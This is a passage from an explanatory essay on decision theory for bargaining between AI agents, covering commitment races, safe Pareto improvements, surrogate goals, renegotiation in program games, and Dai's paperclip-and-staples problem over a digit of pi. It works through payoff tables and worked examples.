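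The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* initially argued that an agent can resist this pressure by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that, if two commitments overlap slightly, the proposed method can stop the clash from escalating into a disaster. In Slepnev's game, an agent that doesn't simulate the human won't give in to a prediction that she will write 9, but she can also write 9 without simulating the agent.

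### Commitments with conditions

The ability to commit can also help both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that agents generally gain from being able to commit if they use this ability carefully. However, a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which would also prevent anyone from correcting a mistaken one.

One remedy is to make commitments depend on each other. As *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, no unconditional commitment by one player leads to mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In 2010, Kalai and colleagues proposed commitments that specify an action for each commitment the other player might make, much like the programs in a program equilibrium. In Slepnev's game, a player could commit to write 5 if the other makes the same commitment, and 9 otherwise. If both players commit to this, each gets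 $5. But the players have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and their ways of implementing commitments may be incompatible.

Delays in verification cause further trouble. In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before either finds out.

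The AIs could try to avoid this by making their commitments revocable, so that each drops its demand if it finds that the other has made an incompatible one. But if one AI knows that the other will drop its demand, it has a strong incentive to make a high demand. Each AI may foresee this and keep its commitment unconditional.

Even if conditional commitments work perfectly, the players still have to agree on which ones to make. A human who expects $9 without an agreement loses $4 by agreeing to an equal split. Whether an agreement benefits her depends on what would have happened without it, and she may misrepresent her expectations to get better terms.

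### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is an agreed change to a game or to the players' strategies that leaves no party worse off, however they would have played otherwise. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea goes back to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. He proposed that a potential victim of threats adopt an extra goal, later called a surrogate goal, such as keeping a certain worthless coin from being destroyed. If the victim gives in to threats against the coin as readily as to threats against its property, a threatener has no reason to threaten the property instead. If the threatener then carries out the threat, the victim loses only the coin.

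Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, show how players can achieve such an improvement by making promises that an observer can check afterwards. In their example, two countries dispute a newly navigable seaway, and each can assert its claim by announcement or by sending its navy. Each can also claim the whole seaway, including the other's territory, but it does better by claiming only the disputed part, whatever the other does. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that neither would normally claim the whole.

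Each country may expect to win the dispute and get a payoff close to 5. No agreed outcome can satisfy both, because their payoffs can total at most 7. Instead, they agree to play a "token game". Each writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they commit to resolving the real dispute by a lottery that depends on what they wrote.

| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Token game |
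|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First sends its navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First announces, second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

An original payoff of v becomes 0.6v + 2, which is never lower than v because no payoff in the original column exceeds 5. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with a 50–50 lottery between war and joint control.) To produce the payoffs 5 and 2, the countries use outcomes they would normally avoid. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1. A lottery in which the first country sends its navy with probability 2/3, and the second does otherwise, gives the first an average of 5 and the second an average of 2.

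The token game has the same strategic structure as the original, so Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the countries would play both the same way. If so, neither country is worse off, whatever they would have done in the original. This assumes less than a prediction of the outcome would, but it could still be wrong. A country that cares about the size of its losses, and not just about how its options compare, might send its navy more readily when war would do less damage.

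*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players destroy some of their own winnings, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. Its experiments used 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced improvements much more often than earlier methods. But a game may have several improvements, and the players have to agree on one. Payments generally made agreement harder, since they can also redistribute the gains.

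Their results imply that token games with payments cannot improve Slepnev's game. A 9–1 split and a 5–5 split each use the whole $10, so one player can gain only if the other loses. An improvement would therefore have to leave a player's payoffs of 9 and 5 unchanged, and the only rescaling that does so leaves every payoff the same.

Contracts with an outsider can help. The players commit to claim the full $10 every time, keep only what their token numbers would have earned them, and give the rest to whoever holds a certificate. They sell the certificate in advance and share the proceeds. If a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the numbers clash, and that otherwise they add up to 10, the certificate is worth $3, so each player gains $1.50 whatever happens. This works only if the buyer cannot influence the game, the players do not commit to strategies before the sale, and the price does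 not affect their beliefs about each other. The scheme does not reduce the human's advantage. If the buyer is sure that the agent will concede to a demand of 9, the certificate is worthless and the split stays at 9–1.

### Renegotiating after a clash

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider program games between players who do have beliefs about each other. Their main example is the matching game with payoffs of 3, 1 and 1, 3, plus a third option that gives each player 1 if both choose it. If each player expects the other to yield, both may submit stubborn programs and get nothing. Renegotiation gives the programs another chance:

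1. Each program contains a default program. If the other program cannot renegotiate, it plays its default.
2. If both can renegotiate, they work out what their defaults would do against each other.
3. Each then names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default result. The set may depend on the other program.
4. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the default result stands.

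DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the players can at least avoid the worst results, even though they now have to agree on an improvement, which might seem to reproduce the original dispute. Each player's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 1 for both players in the matching game. A player can offer to accept outcomes that raise the other's payoff to its minimum and no further. The other then gets no more from the offer than from conceding completely, so the offer gives it no reason to bargain harder.

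If both players make such offers, each gets at least its minimum. They have reason to do so if each is certain that the other will not punish a program for renegotiating or for making this offer, and if each prefers to renegotiate when it expects the same payoff either way. No stronger guarantee holds in general, because players with certain beliefs never get more than the minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

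In Slepnev's game the guarantee is empty, because a 10–0 split is efficient and gives one player nothing. But if the players may write only numbers from 1 to 9, each player's minimum is $1, which is what the agent gets by conceding to 9. If everyone renegotiates in this way and p stays the same, an agent that refuses earns an average of at least 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p dollars. Refusing is then never worse than conceding, so the agent no longer needs to know p to choose between them.

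The fallback also protects the human when she demands too much. Demanding 9 against another 9 used to cost her the $1 she could have had by conceding, but now it may cost her nothing, so both players can demand 9 without risk. If both always demand 9 and renegotiate only to the minimum, each gets $1 and the remaining $8 goes unclaimed.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this danger to moral hazard, as when insurance makes people less careful. Players may agree to renegotiate only with opponents whose demands don't rise as a result, but it is unclear how to define that condition. One version requires an agent to make the same demands whether or not its opponent takes part. Another, which may be harder to satisfy, requires the agent to make the same demands whether or not it expected its opponent to take part.

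The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is also uncertain. An agent might respond to crude signs about its opponent, for fear that an opponent could exploit a more detailed response. It might then bargain harder against any opponent that seems willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players submit their programs simultaneously and can read each other's programs exactly. Their result may not hold if one side moves first.

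Agents may also rule out these remedies by committing too early to something else. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni 2026) describes plans to test whether current AI models behave or reason in ways that would rule them out. The order of commitments may be crucial for surrogate goals. An agent that fixes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may have chosen those demands knowing that it would not bear the harm from a threat. The Center therefore suggests that surrogate goals arguably work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments.

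## Two maximizers bargaining over a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, the predictor pays the reward, so the agent only has to consider how one fixed program would respond to it. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) makes the payer a second agent with its own goal. The reward then depends on what that agent would choose in a mathematically impossible world.

An agent wakes up as a paperclip maximizer, which cares only about the number of paperclips. The predictor tells it that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, the predictor has made a universe that can yield either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and has given the agent control of it. Had the digit been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could yield either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and given a staples maximizer control. The agent calculates the digit and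 confirms that it is odd. A staples maximizer then arrives and asks for control. It argues that, before learning the digit, the agent would have wanted to commit to a deal in which each gives the other control.

| | Digit odd | Digit even |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps control | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10¹⁰ staples |
| The winner hands it over | 10²⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

At even odds, the paperclip maximizer expects 0.5 × 10²⁰ = 5 × 10¹⁹ paperclips with the deal and 0.5 × 10¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁹ without it, a ten-billionth as many. The staples maximizer gains just as much in staples. The exact odds hardly matter. If the digit is even with probability q, the deal is better for the paperclip maximizer whenever q × 10²⁰ is more than (1 − q) × 10¹⁰, or when q is above about one in ten billion.

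Each party counts only its own product, so nobody has to decide how many staples a paperclip is worth. But the two goals must not be directly opposed. A comment under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discusses an agent that wants as many paperclips and as few staples as possible. Its gains in one world would be cancelled by the gains of an agent with the opposite goal in another, so it would have nothing to trade for.

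### A prior is not enough

The number of paperclips comes from this program:

```
def paperclips():
    if digit_of_pi(1000000) % 2 == 1:
        return 0 if paperclip_agent() == "hand over" else 10**10
    return 10**20 if staples_agent() == "hand over" else 0
```

The last line never runs. An agent that searches for proofs finds that keeping control leads to 10¹⁰ paperclips and handing it over leads to none, so it keeps control. In the mugging on a digit of pi, a logical prior that gave each parity a weight of one half would have been enough to make the agent pay. Here it would leave the paperclip maximizer with these averages:

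| | Staples maximizer would hand over | Staples maximizer would keep control |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maximizer hands over** | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 0 |
| **Paperclip maximizer keeps control** | 5 × 10¹⁹ + 5 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that treats the other's policy as fixed does better by 5 × 10⁹ paperclips if it keeps control, whatever that policy is. To justify giving up control, the agent therefore needs a prior over a settled fact and a reason to think that its choice is correlated with the choice of a party that would have power only in an impossible world. A reader asked Dai whether the agent knows that the staples maximizer would have made the same decision. Dai replied that the problem implies this, since there is no point in trading with an unknown algorithm.

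Another reader wondered whether the problem then needs a predictor at all. If the two agents share a decision algorithm, the paperclip maximizer should hand over control as soon as it learns that the universe is better suited to staples, even if it learns this from ordinary cosmology. The reader found that conclusion counterintuitive. A comment under Slepnev's post defends it by supposing that agents play such games in a vast number of parallel universes, with the roles reversed in about half of them, so that handing over control benefits real paperclip maximizers elsewhere. This defense would be sound if those universes existed, but it replaces the impossible world with possible ones, and Dai's story includes only one universe.

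The staples maximizer also assumes it knows which deal the two would have made. Suppose the paperclip maximizer had offered to hand over control only half the time, while the staples maximizer always handed it over. The staples maximizer would still expect 2.5 × 10¹⁹ staples, five billion times what it gets without a deal. Many unequal deals are better than no deal, so even two agents who honour the bargain they would have made need some way to choose one.

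### Knowing that one has won

In the discussion under Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov described the game as one between a winner and a loser. The winner can cooperate, which gives the loser 10²⁰ and the winner nothing, or defect, which gives the winner 10¹⁰ and the loser nothing. Players who don't know which they are do best to agree that the winner will cooperate. But a player who knows it has won can't receive the larger prize, and a player who knows it has lost has nothing to offer. Learning the digit puts the winner in a stronger position and the loser in a weaker one, so they no longer agree to cooperate.

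The result is odd because learning the digit lowers both players' expected payoffs, whichever digit it is. Before they learn it, two players who will cooperate each expect 5 × 10¹⁹. Afterwards the winner gets 10¹⁰ and the loser gets nothing. Nesov defended this result for a while but later withdrew his defence.

Economists know of many bargains that become impossible once the parties know more. For example, nobody will sell fire insurance on a house that has already burned down. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* models negotiators whose only loss from waiting is the chance to insure each other. As they learn more about what the assets will pay, some contracts become unacceptable to one side, so they agree early. In *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*, Perles and Maschler designed a rule for dividing gains under which the parties always prefer an immediate agreement to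 waiting for the uncertainty to resolve.

Nesov's answer correctly describes what ordinary bargainers do once they know who has won. It doesn't settle what an updateless agent should do, because the same description also fits a coin toss. An updateless agent that sees tails in counterfactual mugging also knows it can't get the reward, but it pays anyway. Nesov treated the digit differently because both maximizers can calculate it.

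Dai replied by citing the predictor's offer to replace the agent, before it can calculate the digit, with an AI that will hand over control. He said that if accepting is a mistake, then both his original UDT and UDT2 are wrong, because the original UDT would accept the replacement and UDT2 would hand over control without being replaced.

Nesov asked what such a replacement could achieve, given that the agent could make any decision later, when it had more computing power. He saw two uses. The agent might have less computing power later, or it might need to show its commitment to players who could not follow its later reasoning. Dai had a third use in mind. The agent will later learn the digit, and it expects that knowledge to make it refuse.

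Dai's reply works less well here than the argument about writing a successor does in the mugging, because each maximizer has to supply a bit. In the mugging, one agent supplies one bit and the predictor acts on it. If only the paperclip maximizer accepts a replacement, it gives away 10¹⁰ paperclips when the digit is odd and receives nothing when it is even, so its average falls from 5 × 10⁹ to zero. The replacement benefits it only if the staples maximizer makes the same change, or if each makes its change conditional on the other's. Two agents who met while both were ignorant of the digit could arrange that, but these two made no such arrangement, and the staples maximizer is asking for its benefits anyway.

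Nesov's last suggestion was to treat the problem as having four players: the winner and loser in the real world, and a second pair in the world where the digit is even. The second pair could in principle prove that they are impossible. Nesov compared them to the theory PA plus the claim that PA is inconsistent, which is self-defeating but can still be used for reasoning. All four would set aside the digit and their roles, agree on a policy based on what remained, and then apply it to their own situations. This would restore the deal. However, each player would also have to set aside every other fact from which it could work out the digit, and Nesov did not explain how a player with a working calculator could do that.

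A resemblance was noted in the discussion to Drescher's problem, where an agent also does worse by taking too much information into account. One participant thought the right answer was clearer in Drescher's problem. A likely reason is that an agent that predictably takes one box there receives the million itself, while a paperclip maximizer that hands over control ends up in a universe without paperclips.

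### A problem that is easier to state than to solve

Dai thought his problem avoided the objection that a mugging on a digit of pi is not well defined, because his predictor never has to evaluate the agent. The predictor only builds a universe, assigns control and reports what the other branch of its program would have done. Dai considered how the staples maximizer would judge the agent in the world where the maximizer had control to be "part of the solution, not part of the problem specification".

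Slepnev doubted that this made much difference. To tell whether the offer is fair, the agent has to consider how the staples maximizer would assess it in the impossible world. That looks very similar to the predictor's assessment in the mugging. He added that he might be wrong because the recursion was confusing him.

Dai seems right about the statement of the problem. One could build and run this universe without deciding what follows from a false claim about pi, whereas a mugging requires someone to write the predictor's test first. But Slepnev's worry applies in full to the agent's reasoning. The paperclip maximizer has to suppose that the digit is even and work out whether the staples maximizer would hand over control. The staples maximizer would do so only if it expected the paperclip maximizer to do the same when the digit is odd, which the staples maximizer regards as impossible. The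 paperclip maximizer therefore needs one counterpossible inside another, as the agent in the mugging did. If there is no fact about what would happen in the impossible world, Dai's problem is still well defined, and the natural answer is to keep control.

### Fixing the weights now or calculating them later

In Dai's practical version, two people building an AI together negotiate over its goals. They don't know how capable it will be or how efficiently it will pursue each goal, though they could work out some of this with enough computation. They can agree now on a weighted average of their utility functions, or they can program in both functions separately and let the AI set the weights by a formal bargaining rule once it knows the facts.

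In a mailing-list message, *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs that want to cooperate to companies that can either trade or merge, and suggested that merging might suit AIs much better. The usual proposal is that the merged AI maximises a weighted average of the original AIs' utilities. This is based on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If a group's choices obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and the group respects unanimous preferences, it must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that the theorem does not identify the weights.

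Suppose an AI acting for Ann and Ben will have 10 units of resources. If a hard mathematical statement is true, each unit produces 3 units of utility for Ann or 1 for Ben. If it is false, each produces 1 for Ann or 3 for Ben. Without an agreement, both get nothing. With equal weights, the AI maximises the sum of their utilities, so it spends everything on the person who gets more utility per unit. If it instead learns whether the statement is true and then applies the Nash bargaining solution, it maximises the product of their gains. With x units spent on Ann and the statement true, the product is 3x(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The split is also equal when the statement is false.

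| | Statement true (Ann, Ben) | Statement false (Ann, Ben) | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, fixed now | 30, 0 | 0, 30 | 15, 15 |
| Nash solution, applied later | 15, 5 | 5, 15 | 10, 10 |

Before they know the fact, both prefer to fix the weights. Once they know it, one of them gets nothing from the AI they built together, and would have had 5 under the other arrangement. Ben can't object that the first row is too risky, because the utilities already reflect each person's attitude to risk. The example is a small version of the paperclips and staples case, where the winner's universe is always better suited to the loser's goal.

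The difference comes from the timing as much as from the rule. If Ann and Ben apply the Nash solution now, to plans that cover both cases, it also gives them 15 each. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that welfare economists distinguish between judging people's preferences before uncertainty resolves and after. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, proved that any efficient rule that meets a certain linearity condition must maximise a weighted sum of utilities. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, explains the idea behind this condition using an arbitrator who doesn't know which options there will be and plans a result for each case. The average of those results must be what the rule selects from the average of the cases. The Nash solution fails this condition here, since it gives 10 each if the AI applies it case by case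 and 15 each if Ann and Ben apply it in advance.

An AI that follows the Nash solution also can't be an ordinary maximizer of expected utility. If the 10 units were indivisible, the AI would toss a coin for them, and would strictly prefer the toss to giving them to either person outright. Peitler points out that an expected utility maximizer values a coin toss at the average value of its two results, so it can't prefer the toss to both.

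These are reasons to fix the weights, but they depend on the odds. If the statement is true with probability p, Ben expects 30(1 − p) from fixed weights and 15 − 10p from later bargaining, so he should prefer fixed weights only if p is below 3/4. Suppose he agrees to fixed weights because he puts p at 50%, when someone who had thought harder would have put it at 90%. At 90%, fixed weights give him 3 on average, while later bargaining would have given him 6. This illustrates Dai's worry that weights chosen in ignorance will turn out to be wrong. One reader applied the worry to conflicts within a single person, who should perhaps keep the conflicting selves separate until more facts are known. Another replied that keeping them separate is the safe default anyway, since one shouldn't discard information without understanding whether it matters.

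Peitler and Schlag's weights depend on whether options from the impossible world count. Their method sets each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, then adds the scores. If only feasible options count, and the digit is odd, 10¹⁰ paperclips score 1 for the paperclip maximizer and 10²⁰ staples score 1 for the staples maximizer, so an impartial planner would be indifferent between them. A second version of the rule counts all possible options, including those that aren't currently feasible. If those include 10²⁰ paperclips, 10¹⁰ paperclips score only one ten-billionth, and the planner would choose staples. Peitler and Schlag take "possible" to mean conceivable. Dai's problem started with the question of whether 10²⁰ paperclips are conceivable when producing them would require a different digit of pi.

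### Whose ignorance counts

Suppose instead that Ann has a faster computer and works out whether the statement is true before they negotiate. If it is true, she wants equal weights now, because they give her 30 instead of 15. If it is false, she wants to leave the weights until later, because she then gets 5 instead of nothing. If Ben doesn't know about her calculation, he still gives the statement even odds and will agree to either proposal, so Ann averages 17.5 and he averages 7.5. If he does know, he can infer from a proposal to fix the weights now that the statement is true and that he would get nothing, so he refuses. They then always bargain later and average 10 each, which is 5 less than Ann would average if she lacked the faster computer and Ben knew it.

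The weights could also depend on who turns out to be right. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied a machine that acts for two players with different beliefs, and showed that fixed weights are inefficient by the players' own beliefs. The machine should instead evaluate each player's interests by that player's beliefs, and over time shift priority towards whoever better predicted what it observes. Critch's result concerns observations. If it were extended to calculations, Ann's priority relative to Ben's would double each time she was certain of a true statement to which he gave even odds. After ten such statements, it would be 1,024 times as large. Ben would accept this in advance only if he didn't realise that Ann could calculate the answers.

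Dai's third option is for the parties to bargain as though they knew less than they do. Ann and Ben would fix the weights at even odds, as if Ann had not yet done her calculation, and each would get 15 on average. When the statement is false, Ann would have to give up a guaranteed 5 to keep to a bargain she never made.

This option also needs a rule for how far back to go. Dai asked what deal the agent would have made if it hadn't known that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. One participant suggested going back only to the point when an agent could first make a general commitment, which for an AI would mean using its programmer's state of knowledge. If the programmer is unsure of the millionth digit, the AI may treat it as uncertain too. Another participant concluded that a paperclip maximizer whose builder had the right computational limits would have been built to accept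 the deal. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the agent similarly inherits its logical prior from creators who couldn't calculate the fact.

That rule gives one agent a definite starting point, but two agents' creators may differ in ability. Suppose the paperclip maximizer's programmer could calculate the digit and the staples maximizer's could not. The paperclip maximizer inherits the knowledge that the digit is odd and keeps control. The staples maximizer inherits a 50% probability for each parity, but it has no reason to give up control in the even world to an agent that would not have given it up in the odd one. One creator who can calculate the digit is therefore enough to prevent the deal. To restore it, both agents would have to adopt a state of ignorance that one of their creators was never in.

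Agents built on equal computers can still have different starting points. A comment under Slepnev's post suggests that two updateless agents might fail to cooperate because their preferences were fixed at different, arbitrary moments, even though each is consistent over time by its own standard. Suppose two programmers with identical machines are calculating the millionth digit in the background, and both machines finish on Monday night. The programmer who completes her agent on Monday afternoon gives it even odds, while the one who completes his on Tuesday morning gives it the answer. The agents then can't make the deal, although they follow the same decision theory.
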